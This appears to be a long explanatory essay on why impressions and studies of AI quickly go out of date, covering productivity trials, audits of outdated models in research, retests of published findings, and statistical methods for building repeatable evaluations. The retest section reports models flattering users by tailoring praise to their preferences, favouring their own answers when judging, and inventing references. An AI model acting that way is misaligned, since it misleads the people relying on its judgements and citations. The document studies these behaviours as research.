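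The users had some reason to be disappointed, since GPT-5 was not far ahead of its rivals. But their disappointment was poor evidence that progress since 2023 had slowed.

### Feeling faster while working more slowly

People can also believe that AI is helping them when it isn't. METR tested this with a randomised trial in the first half of 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 experienced programmers to work on large open-source projects, whose code is public. They had worked on these projects for five years on average. They completed 246 real jobs, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours each. METR chose at random, with equal odds, whether they could use AI on each job. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude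 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models.

The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed the saving had been 20%. In fact, jobs took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Predictions by economists and machine-learning researchers were even further off.

The programmers predicted reasonably well which jobs would take longest, with or without AI, but they misjudged the difference AI made. That difference is hard for a programmer to judge because they do each job only once and never learn how long it would have taken the other way. With AI, they wrote less code and searched for less information, but spent time writing requests, waiting for replies and checking them. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the time seem shorter.

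The trial was small, and its confidence interval for the increase in task time ran from 2% to 39%. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to all programming. These programmers knew their projects extremely well, so AI had less to add. It could still save time on new projects or unfamiliar code.

A similar error appears in much simpler tasks. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran three studies with 2,691 people, using tasks such as adding two numbers or naming an Olympic medallist. One group predicted that AI would save 55.7 seconds per task on average. When other people did the tasks, AI saved 7.5 seconds, too little to rule out chance. On the easier versions, it made them ten seconds slower. People accurately predicted how long the tasks would take without AI, but tasks with AI took about twice as long as they expected, largely because writing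 the request was slow.

Practice made this worse. After doing two tasks with AI, people were more inclined to believe it saved time, and they chose it for 44.5% of the next tasks, compared with 27.7% among those who had worked alone. Every task could be finished in under five minutes without help, so the study can't show whether people also overestimate the savings on long ones.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, using newer tools, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The first trial had found that AI slowed programmers down, but by February 2026 the second suggested that it sped them up. METR found that the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more), though neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

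METR nevertheless thinks that AI was probably saving these programmers time and that the trial understates how much. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some jobs for the same reason, probably those on which AI would have helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put more people off. Some programmers ran several AI agents at once, so they found it hard to say how long each job had taken. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) therefore calls this type of trial "now unreliable", though it also says the data suggest a material speed-up from newer models.

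The change is easy to miss. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, reports that the follow-up left the estimate for the original programmers "essentially unchanged". The review seems to overlook that the first trial's 19% was extra time and the follow-up's 18% was time saved. Anyone who still cites the first trial as proof that AI slows experienced programmers down is now probably underrating AI.

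The follow-up doesn't show whether programmers still overestimate the time they save. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. The median estimate of how much AI increased the value of their work was lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR asked. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people METR contacted by email replied, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented. Many of these workers probably do benefit from AI, but less than they say.

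### Asking for the same thing every time

Instead of relying on memory, some people give every new model the same request. Willison asks language models to write code that draws a pelican riding a bicycle. Mollick has asked successive image generators for an otter using wifi on an aeroplane. Since the request stays the same, a difference between two pictures can't come from a change of task. The old pictures also remain available for comparison, which makes this habit a good defence against rising expectations.

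But one picture per model is a very small sample. Suppose an older model draws a good pelican 40% of the time and a newer one 60% of the time. With one drawing from each, the newer model looks better in 36% of comparisons, worse in 16%, and no different in 48%. Even with ten drawings from each, the newer model produces more good ones only 76% of the time. Someone who makes ten drawings and posts only the best will almost always have a good pelican from either model, which hides the improvement.

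A request can also become a less reliable test once many people know about it, because examples of it can end up in a model's training data and companies have a reason to train models on it. The model's pelicans could then improve much faster than its other drawings. A tester can check by asking for something equally odd, such as a badger driving a tractor. If the badger is far worse than the pelican, the pelican is no longer a fair sample of how well the model draws. Keeping the request private avoids this problem, but then other people can't repeat the test.

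Even a fresh, private drawing test covers only drawing. The tenant would learn more from a few questions about deposits with known answers.

### Questions to ask about an impression

These questions work for anyone's impression of AI, including one's own:

- Which system was it: which model, on a free or a paid plan, and with or without web search?
- When did the person use it, and have newer versions come out since?
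- What exactly was the task, and is the conclusion about that task or about AI in general?
- How many times did the person try, and did they count the failures as well as the successes?
- Who checked the result, and against what? A feeling of having saved time needs a timed comparison, just as a court ruling needs looking up.

The tenant knows the date and the task, but tried only once and never found out which model had written the answer.

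## Checking which system a published study tested

Like the tenant, people who read published research often learn the result but not which system produced it. Writing and reviewing a paper also takes months, so a study can be out of date before anyone reads it. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) describes a study that found that using AI for therapy may breach ethical standards. The researchers had tested models such as GPT-3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3 Haiku, many of them outdated by then. The study can't show whether newer models have the same problem.

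### How far behind the frontier

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how common this is. They searched OpenAlex, a large index of academic work, for papers about language models published between January 2022 and April 2026, and found 112,303 candidates. Of these, 18,574 met their conditions, mainly that a paper tested at least one named model on a practical task, in a field such as medicine, law or programming, and reported a numerical result. An AI model sorted the papers by their titles and abstracts, and Gringras and Salahshoor coded a sample by hand to check the results.

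For each paper, they compared the strongest model it covered with the frontier at the time of the test. They measured the gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's scale that combines scores from many benchmarks and sets GPT-5 at 150 points. Across the 12,668 papers they could place on this scale, the median gap was 10.45 points. That is about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 142.0, and Claude Opus 4.5, which scores 149.9. The gap grew by 4.07 points a year.

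The gap between the models researchers test and the frontier can widen without researchers getting slower, because year-old models fall further behind when the frontier speeds up. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) measured the age of the models in 1,845 publications and found that the median model was 474 days old when the study appeared online. The yearly median was 246 days in 2023, 482 in 2024, 557 in 2025 and 531 in 2026. The 2023 figure is low partly because ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so there were few old models to test. Ages have changed much less since 2024, which suggests that much of the recent widening comes from faster progress at the frontier.

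An age of 474 days is high at the current pace, because METR's 3.6-month doubling time implies that time horizons grow about 20-fold over that period.

### What happens when the test date is missing

Most papers don't say when the tests took place. Gringras and Salahshoor found a test date in only 18.4% of the papers whose full text they could process. For papers without a date, they assumed testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the day the model came out if that was later.

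This assumption greatly affects the result. Among the 746 papers that stated their test date and tested a model with an ECI score, the median gap was 3.52 points, about a third of the headline figure.

The assumed dates may often be too late. Suppose a paper published on 1 December 2025 was based on tests run that January. The rule would place the tests in early June and compare the model with the best one available then. The paper would look worse because of about five months of progress made after the tests.

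But the papers that give a date may also be unusual, because researchers who record it may be more careful in general and choose newer models. Gringras and Salahshoor mention an earlier check by Ko and colleagues, in which 50.9% of 159 medical papers in leading journals gave the date, so dated papers probably come disproportionately from such journals. If both explanations are partly right, the gap for a typical paper is between 3.52 and 10.45 points. The median paper was behind the frontier on either calculation, so that part of the finding doesn't depend on the assumed dates.

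Vague model names cause a similar problem. When a paper mentioned only "ChatGPT", the audit treated it as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023. When Gringras and Salahshoor instead chose the most likely version for the date, the median gap fell to 9.01 points.

### Old models, small models and unknown settings

Gringras and Salahshoor distinguish three reasons why a published result may not reflect the frontier. The first is time lag, meaning that a newer, better model had come out before the test.

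Tier lag means that researchers tested a smaller model, such as GPT-4o mini, when a stronger one from the same family, such as GPT-4o, was already available. The audit counts this only if the two models came out within 90 days of each other, which keeps tier lag mostly separate from model age. It found such a stronger model for 4,014 papers.

The third reason is that a paper may name the model but omit its configuration, such as whether it could reason at length, search the web or use other tools. Among papers that tested models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% of the full texts and 2.2% of the abstracts disclosed whether that mode was on.

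These shortfalls can compound. Gringras and Salahshoor imagine nine settings that each reduce a system's performance by 10%. If the losses multiply, 0.9⁹, or about 39%, of the performance remains. They acknowledge that real settings interact and can offset one another, so the example illustrates how small losses can accumulate but can't be used to correct an actual score.

Abstracts often omit these details. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general instead of the models tested, and that the odds of this rose by 23% with each year of publication. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, Turner (2026) describes an April 2026 paper in PLOS One which concluded that doctoral students consistently outperform generative AI on fill-in-the-blank and long-answer questions. The study tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Turner considers it well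 designed and notes that it acknowledges this limitation in its discussion section.

The journal had received that paper in December 2025, so part of the delay came before submission. Turner advises researchers to put papers online before peer review, which should shorten the rest of the delay. *When Technology Outruns Science* reports that in 2023 the median model was 142 days old in preprints and 261 days old in journal articles.

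Gringras and Salahshoor also propose a 13-item reporting checklist, VERSIO-AI, which covers details such as the exact snapshot, the test date, the access tier, the reasoning mode and effort, and the tools and surrounding software. They want journals to enforce it and funders to make grants conditional on it. They have also built a web tool that generates an audit report on a paper from its DOI, the permanent identifier that most journal articles carry.

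Authors need to record these details when they run their tests, because later readers may be unable to recover them. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) lists fifteen models used in one research project. By 17 August 2026, ten no longer accepted queries, so nobody could repeat those tests exactly.

### When an older model is a reasonable choice

Gringras and Salahshoor stress that a study's conclusions can still be correct even if it tested a model far behind the frontier. A frontier model might fail at the same task for the same reason. They did not rerun any of the studies, so they don't know how many of the conclusions would change with a better model.

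The researchers also checked whether papers with negative conclusions about AI had tested weaker models than papers with positive ones, but could not establish that they had. So it would be a mistake to dismiss only the critical studies as outdated, since favourable results can go out of date too.

Researchers can also reply that people often use cheap or older models. A hospital may have approved one particular model, and a student may have only a free account. Gringras and Salahshoor planned to address this by comparing each tested model with the best affordable one, counting a model as affordable if it cost at most ten times as much as the cheapest basic model on the market. They didn't run this comparison because they lacked past prices, so their audit doesn't show how far the tested models were from those that ordinary users had at the time.

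A test of a free chatbot in 2025 is good evidence about what its users got that year. It doesn't support the conclusion that AI can't do the task, and it may not describe what free users get in December 2026.

### Fifty findings, tested again

The best way to find out whether an old result still holds is to repeat the test on newer systems. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, did this for 50 widely cited findings about language models. They ran the setup from each original paper on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they then fitted a trend line to the effect by model release date. On their scale, 1 means the effect is as strong as in the original paper and 0 means it has disappeared. They counted a finding as expired if its trend line had fallen to 0.2 or less by September 2026.

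| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters, inventing references, abandoning correct answers when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Mistakes in specialist subjects, invented software packages, some social biases |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgement |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Favouring one's own answers when judging, praise that follows the user's preference, uneven "random" numbers |

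Failures of ability were the most likely to disappear, while preferences and habits of judgement tended to last. This fits with AI systems improving faster at work whose answers are easy to check. Questions of judgement, such as how much praise an essay deserves, often have no agreed answer to check against.

A broad label like "flattery" can mislead. Newer models were much less likely than older ones to give up a correct answer when a user objected, but their praise followed the user's preferences more closely. Someone who had read about only one of these results could think that flattery had been solved, or that every form of it was getting worse.

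The expired findings stopped holding about 16 months after publication on average, according to Губайловский's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a news report in the Russian magazine TechInsider. Models stopped overthinking simple arithmetic within six weeks of the paper that described the problem, while a tendency to describe Black women as "resilient" lasted more than three years.

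The 16-month average understates how long a typical finding in this sample lasted, because it covers only the findings that had already expired. Two years after publication, about 60% of the weaknesses were still visible in new models. However, Queen and Zou found that most of the effects had either disappeared or substantially diminished within 15 months.

There are two more reasons not to apply these rates to every study. Queen and Zou chose widely cited findings, and companies have a strong incentive to fix famous failures, so obscure ones may last longer. Also, an expired finding can still be true of some individual models, because the verdict depends on the trend across all models.

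The computer scientist Ehud Reiter (2026) argues in *comparing performance of llms is not very interesting* that nobody should care which of two obsolete models was better, but that a problem shared by every model in a study is more interesting because it may be general. Finding a problem in every model helps rule out a quirk of one model, but an old study's finding may still be out of date, since a whole generation of models can share a weakness that the next generation doesn't have.

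How often models invent references is among the clearest changes. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works cited by GPT-3.5 and 18% of those cited by GPT-4 did not exist. Queen and Zou found that GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a reference when given the same prompts, though some other models still did.

Fake references can remain a problem in published work even when the newest models seldom produce them, because some papers containing them will stay in circulation for years. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 were hallucinated by AI.

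### Developer interface or public website

People may disagree about whether a study tested the right version of a product, even when the study names the model and the date. Developers connect their programs to a model through an application programming interface (API), while the public normally uses a website or app, where the company can add its own instructions, safeguards and tools.

Chatbots' answers about elections have led to disputes of this kind. In January 2024, election officials and AI researchers met at Columbia University and asked ChatGPT-4, Llama 2, Gemini, Claude and Mixtral basic questions, such as where to find the nearest polling place. Fortune (2024) reported that all five models failed to some degree.

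Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports that two of the companies said the testers had missed their election safeguards by using the developer interface (API). Representatives of Meta and Google expected the public versions of their chatbots to best reflect their work on accuracy. Anthropic's representative said that its safeguards would reach the Claude chatbot first and that the company hoped to improve the API version later.

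The companies' objection was fair if the claim was about what voters see on a chatbot's website. But other businesses build apps on the API, and people who use those apps may get answers without the safeguards, so the test was still relevant to them.

Testers can largely settle such a dispute by putting a random sample of the same questions to the website and the API on the same day. If the error rates are similar, the choice of interface can't explain much of the result. Both sets of answers need to come from the same period because an API can change too. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot interfaces, found a complete reversal in behaviour between two tests of the same API connection, two months apart.

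A larger sample doesn't correct for differences in how testers accessed each system. For the 2026 US midterms, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned an analysis of 151,872 answers from seven platforms, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Google's AI Overviews. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports substantial differences in accuracy between the platforms. With so many answers, chance has little effect on the overall result. But if testers reached one company's model through an API without its safeguards and another's through its website, the interface could account for part of the difference between them, and asking more questions would only measure that difference more precisely.

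### Taking one headline apart

In November 2025, the technology site Tech.co reported on research from Deakin University under the headline "ChatGPT Fabricates References More Than Half the Time" (Mallett, 2025). The study, *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (Linardon, Jarman and colleagues, 2025), supports a much narrower claim.

ChatGPT produced 176 references, of which 35 (19.9%) did not exist. Another 64 were real works with at least one mistake, most often a wrong or invalid DOI. The "more than half" figure combines the two groups, for a total of 99 references (56.2%). Mallett gives both percentages in the article, but the headline counts a real paper with a wrong page number as a fabrication.

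Mallett doesn't say which model the study tested. It was GPT-4o, which Linardon and colleagues call the most recent version of GPT, although OpenAI had already released GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1.

The test ran in June 2025, and the results were published on 12 November. OpenAI had released GPT-5 in August, so the headline was already about the previous generation of models. By December 2026 the result is about a year and a half old.

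GPT-4o was the full-sized model of its family and ChatGPT's usual model at the time, so it was a sensible choice for studying what ordinary users would get. OpenAI also offered a stronger but slower reasoning model, o3, which had been available since April.

Each review began in a new session with a plain request for about 2,000 words and at least 20 references. Linardon and colleagues avoided more elaborate prompts, including ones that supply the model with sources, to imitate typical use. They don't say in their methods section whether ChatGPT could search the web, which could matter as much here as for the tenant's court rulings.

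The 176 references came from six reviews of three mental disorders. The share that did not exist ranged from 1 in 35 for a general review of depression to 11 in 24 for a specialised review of binge eating disorder. The average across six reviews isn't a reliable rate for references in general, and a different choice of disorders could easily have raised or lowered it.

Queen and Zou's retest of newer models suggests that the rate of invented references would now be far lower. But they used Walters and Wilder's prompts, which covered many subjects, and their results show that mistakes in specialist subjects have declined without disappearing. Their finding also covers only references that don't exist, not how often newer models get the details of a real reference wrong.

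An accurate headline in November 2025 would have been something like "GPT-4o invented a fifth of its references in six mental health reviews in June". Someone reading it in December 2026 could see that it described an old model and would know which test to repeat on the model they use.

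## Building a test that can be repeated

A tester who plans ahead can avoid most of the problems with old impressions and studies, such as missing dates and unnamed models. Suppose the tenant now volunteers at an advice centre for renters. The centre is considering a chatbot for finding court rulings about deposits, and it expects to reconsider its choice as chatbots change.

### Start from a decision

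The centre should begin by writing down the decision that depends on the result. "Should volunteers ask the chatbot for rulings, if they look up each one before using it?" is specific enough to set a pass mark for, whereas "Is AI good at law?" is too vague to test. If a correct ruling saves a volunteer 30 minutes and a wrong one wastes 10, the chatbot saves time overall if it is right more than a quarter of the time. If nobody looked up the rulings, the centre would need a success rate close to 100%.

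The decision also determines which system to test. If volunteers would use the free app with web search, a score from a paid model without search is not much help.

Next, the centre should describe the population of tasks, here all the deposit questions that clients bring in a year. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, unseen pool. The score then estimates how well the system would do on the whole pool, with a margin of error. This estimate applies only to that pool, so good results on deposits would not show that the chatbot can handle evictions.

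### Drawing and scoring the questions

The centre can number last year's enquiries, use a computer to pick some at random, and remove the personal details. Volunteers picking cases from memory would probably choose too many strange ones. The centre can leave out enquiries that have no clear answer, but it should note how many it left out, because the score then applies only to the clear ones.

A random draw also gives the right mix of easy and hard questions for the centre's decision. The mix is harder to choose for someone who wants to follow progress for years. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a thousand questions of similar difficulty can detect small differences between systems near that level, but not between much weaker or stronger ones. A wider mix covers more levels but has fewer questions at each, so the results are noisier. The centre could add some harder questions for later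 years and report the results on those separately.

The test should also exclude near-duplicate questions. SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, originally had many. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), which introduced a cleaned set of 1,000 questions, explains that the near-duplicates made it hard to tell better recall from overfitting to the benchmark.

The centre should keep most of the questions private, perhaps publishing a few as examples. The chatbot's provider still receives every question, so the centre should switch off any setting that lets the provider train on the centre's chats.

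The centre needs to set the scoring rule before anyone sees an answer. For example, a reply might count as correct only if the ruling exists and supports the point. The rule should also cover how to score a real ruling with the wrong year, and a reply in which the chatbot says it doesn't know. Such choices can change the result. In the Deakin study of invented references, the error rate rose from 20% to 56% when mistakes in real references were counted.

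Large benchmarks often use an AI model to grade the answers, and changing the grader can change the scores. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the grading models for three of its tests and updated a fourth test's tasks and grader. Most models' scores on its Intelligence Index changed by less than a point, but one model gained 2.7 points. A tester who changes graders should therefore regrade the old answers.

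### What to record

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Snapshot | Model name and version, or "free app, model not shown" |
| Date | 1 December 2026 |
| Configuration | Default reasoning effort, web search on, no added instructions, one attempt per question |
| Cost | Price and waiting time per answer |
| Raw outputs | The full text of every reply, including links |

Cost belongs on the list because a system can often score higher when it is run in a more expensive configuration. If a score rises by five points while the price per answer triples, some of the gain may come from the extra spending.

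Keeping the raw outputs lets the tester correct scoring mistakes later. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes one such mistake in a programming test. The firm had given each program 60 seconds to run, which failed some that were slow but correct, so it raised the limit to 300 seconds and regraded the test.

Some services let the user set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words. Setting it to zero makes the answers more consistent, but Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise, because it changes the system being tested. It can also make the score less precise. Suppose a model's chance of getting a true-or-false question right varies evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. At temperature zero, it would always correctly answer the questions where its chance was above 50% and always miss the rest. That triples the variance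 that comes from the choice of questions, which repeating the same questions can't reduce.

### When to test

The growth formula for old results also gives how often to test. If an ability doubles every *d* months, the tester needs a new result at least every *d* × log₂(*f*) months to keep the error caused by a result's age below a factor of *f*.

| Largest acceptable error | Ability doubles every 3.6 months | Ability doubles every 7 months |
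|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.25 | Every 1.2 months | Every 2.3 months |
| Factor of 1.5 | Every 2.1 months | Every 4.1 months |
| Factor of 2 | Every 3.6 months | Every 7 months |

This rule suits quantities that can keep doubling, such as time horizons. For a success rate, which can't, dividing the acceptable error in percentage points by the expected yearly gain gives the time between tests in years. If success rises by about 10 points a year, as Mertens and colleagues found for some job tasks, testing every six months keeps the error to about 5 points.

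The centre should test on fixed calendar dates and again whenever the chatbot's provider releases a model that volunteers could use. Keeping the two series separate helps, because release tests show what a new model has added, while calendar tests can reveal changes that nobody announced. If the old snapshot is still available after a release, the centre should test both snapshots in the same week.

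### How many questions

Say the chatbot answers 35 of 50 questions correctly, or 70%. The standard error, which measures how far a score typically differs from the true rate by chance, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share correct and *n* is the number of questions. Here it is √(0.7 × 0.3/50), or about 6.5 percentage points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, about 13 points either way, so the true rate could plausibly be from 57% to 83%. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

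Detecting a change takes even more questions. Suppose a new version raises the true rate from 70% to 75%. To keep false alarms to 5%, the tester should report a change only if the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors. The observed difference will exceed that threshold 80% of the time if the true difference is 0.84 standard errors above it. For an 80% chance of detection, the five-point rise must therefore equal 2.8 standard errors of the difference.

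If each version gets its own random set of *n* questions, the variances of the two scores add up. The standard error of the difference is √((0.7 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.25)/*n*), or √(0.3975/*n*). Setting 2.8 times this equal to 0.05 gives

*n* = 2.8² × 0.3975/0.05² ≈ 1,250 questions per version.

The tester can do much better by asking both versions the same questions and looking at the change on each one. Suppose 10% of the answers turn from wrong to right and 5% turn from right to wrong. The change on a question is then +1 in 10% of cases, −1 in 5% and 0 in the rest. Its average is 0.05 and its variance is 0.10 + 0.05 − 0.05² = 0.1475, so

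*n* = 2.8² × 0.1475/0.05² ≈ 460 questions.

Pairing helps because most questions are easy for both versions or hard for both, so differences in difficulty between questions cancel out. If the two versions' successes were unrelated, 22.5% of answers would change from wrong to right and 17.5% from right to wrong, and the paired formula would again give 1,250.

Miller derives a more general version of this formula and uses it to suggest that new benchmarks have at least 1,000 questions. Few small organisations could manage that. With 50 shared questions, and 5% of answers changing from right to wrong, a rise must be about 20 points for the centre to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With 200 questions, the rise must be about 8 points. If success improves by 10 points a year, monthly tests of 50 questions would mostly produce noise.

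The centre can check a small paired test by counting how many answers changed in each direction. If the two versions are equally good, a changed answer is as likely to have gone from wrong to right as from right to wrong. If six answers changed, all six would go the same way by chance about 3% of the time (2 × 0.5⁶), so that result would be fairly good evidence of a difference. If only five changed, all five would go the same way about 6% of the time.

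### Repeats, related questions and zero failures

The noise in a score comes partly from the choice of questions and partly from variation in the chatbot's answers. According to *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software tool for comparing test results, when the same model is tested twice, its two scores can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

Repeating each question reduces only the noise from random variation in the model's answers. In Miller's example, where the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, asking each one twice cuts the variance of the score by a third and asking four times cuts it by half, but more repeats can never cut it by more than two thirds.

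New questions are therefore usually more useful than repeats. Under the same assumption, asking 200 questions once gives a margin of error of about 7 points, while asking 50 questions four times gives a margin of about 10. Repeats are still needed to measure how often a system succeeds on every attempt, and they help when the tester has run out of good questions. Miller calculates that with 198 questions, going from one to ten answers per question lowers the smallest detectable difference between two models from 13.2 points to 7.5.

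Related questions also provide less information than the same number of independent ones. If the centre asks five questions about each of ten leases, a chatbot that misreads one lease may get all five wrong. Statisticians call such groups of questions clusters. For equal clusters of *m* questions whose results have a correlation of *r*, the variance of the average score grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With five questions per lease and a correlation of 0.3, that factor is 2.2, so the 50 questions provide about as much information as 23 independent ones. The margin of error grows from 13 points to about 19.

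Real benchmarks also contain related questions, which add less information than independent ones. The mathematics benchmark MGSM asks the same 250 questions in ten languages. Miller found that the correct standard error was 1.88 times the one that treats all 2,500 questions as independent, so they give about as much precision as 700 independent questions. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one that assumes independence.

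*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small. The true margins would then be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide as the published ones. Treating each lease and all its questions as one unit when calculating the margin corrects for clustering.

The usual formula also gives a misleading margin when a test finds no failures. If the chatbot invents no rulings in 50 answers, the formula gives a margin of zero, as though the chatbot could never invent one. A better approach is to find the highest failure rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no failures. With a failure rate *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* answers is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which equals 0.05 when *p* is about 3/*n*. So 50 answers without a failure rule out failure rates above about 6% with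 95% confidence, and ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300. This rule also assumes that the questions are independent and come from the right population.

### When the test has to change

The centre will eventually have to change its test. The law may change, a question may turn out to be ambiguous, or the chatbot may start getting nearly everything right. Once the questions or the scoring rule change, new scores are on a different scale from the old ones, and joining them into one line can hide progress or show progress that didn't happen.

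Suppose the old snapshot scored 70% on the old questions and scores 55% on a harder set the centre writes later. A new snapshot that scores 63% on the harder set is eight points better than the old one, although comparing its score with the original 70% would suggest a seven-point decline. The centre can make the right comparison only if it runs the harder set on the old snapshot as well.

Claude Opus 5 scored 63 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index in August 2026, and Gemini 4 Neon scored 61 in November, but these scores can't be compared directly because the firm revised the index in between. According to its version history, eight versions were in use between June and November.

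One of those revisions involved AA-Omniscience, the firm's test of factual knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* explains that the October 2026 version dropped saturated questions, which lowered most models' scores even though the models had not become worse. The firm plotted each model's old score against its new one, so readers can see how much the change in questions affected each score.

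A change in the instructions can matter even more than a change in the questions. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* reports the share of 1,000 questions that a model answers correctly. With no added instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of them, so it could not have scored more than 18%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%. On 27 August 2026, Epoch AI began telling models to give their best guess because there was no penalty for being wrong. Across the models it retested, the average share of questions declined fell from 15% to under 1%.

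Epoch AI retired the old scores. Adding a fixed number of points to every old score would not have worked, because a model that had declined 82% of the questions could gain far more points than one that had declined 2%. For the same reason, a tester should compare old and new versions of a test on several systems instead of one. Retiring the scores left any model that Epoch AI did not test again out of the new series. But keeping them would have made some models appear to have gained a lot of knowledge when the increase came entirely from an instruction.

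If running both full tests is too expensive, the tester can link the two versions by including some identical questions in both. These linking questions should cover the same topics and range of difficulty as the rest of the test, and their instructions and scoring should stay the same.

### Putting different tests on one scale

Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, uses linking questions to put results from different tests on one scale. It gives each system an ability, θ, and each question a difficulty, *b*. The chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between them:

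P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

If a system's ability equals a question's difficulty, its chance of success is 50%. The discrimination, *a*, measures how sharply that chance rises as ability passes difficulty. A system one unit above a question's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time when *a* = 1 and 88% of the time when *a* = 2.

Suppose *a* is 1 for every question and all the old questions have a difficulty of 0. An old snapshot gets 73% of them right, so its ability is about 1. It gets 50% on a new set, so those questions have a difficulty of about 1. A new snapshot that never took the old test gets 73% on the new set, so its ability is about 2. Both snapshots scored 73%, but on different tests, and the new one's ability is about one unit higher.

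Linking works poorly when systems get nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong, because the calculation uses log-odds. One more correct answer raises the log-odds by 0.1 when a system has 35 out of 50 correct and by 0.7 when it has 48, and at 50 the log-odds are infinite. The centre should therefore add harder questions while the chatbot is still getting some of the old ones wrong.

Fitting a separate difficulty and discrimination for every question requires results from many systems, so a small organisation is usually better off running both tests on the same few systems. The full method is useful for groups that collect results from many benchmarks.

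### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this kind of model to whole benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) treats each benchmark as one large question, with its own difficulty and slope, and uses an AI model's score in place of the chance of a correct answer. A computer then searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores at once.

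The dataset had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations, but models with scores on more than one benchmark connect them. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* gives an example with three mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K (school problems), OTIS Mock AIME (competition problems) and FrontierMath (harder still). No model in its data has scores on both GSM8K and FrontierMath. But GPT-4 and a few others have scores on GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME, and many later models have scores on OTIS Mock AIME and FrontierMath, so OTIS Mock AIME links the other two. Of these three benchmarks, Llama 2 70B has a score only on GSM8K and o1 at high effort only on FrontierMath, yet the index can place them on the same scale, at 117 and 141.

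The formula depends only on differences between ability and difficulty, so the scale has no natural zero or unit. Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index now uses 41 benchmarks, and each model needs results on at least four. Epoch AI refits the index as new data arrive, so a model's score can shift slightly even when its own results stay the same. An ECI score is therefore best quoted with the date it was looked up.

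*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compared ECI with an index based on different benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions, which gives some reason to trust the ranking. But the two indexes could share a bias if companies train their models for benchmarks in general. Epoch AI acknowledges that this can make ECI overrate some models, and thinks the developers of downloadable models may train for benchmarks more aggressively.

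The index also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involved images. The advice centre would learn more from testing models on 50 of its own questions than from a small difference in ECI. The distances between scores also depend on the assumed S-shaped curve, so the index is better evidence of which model is ahead than of how far ahead it is.

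### Saturated questions

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated, with older ones more likely to be. It counts a benchmark as saturated when the differences between the top models are too small to distinguish from noise and their scores are close to the highest level that seems achievable. If the top models are tied at a low score, it calls the benchmark stagnated, because better models could still pull ahead.

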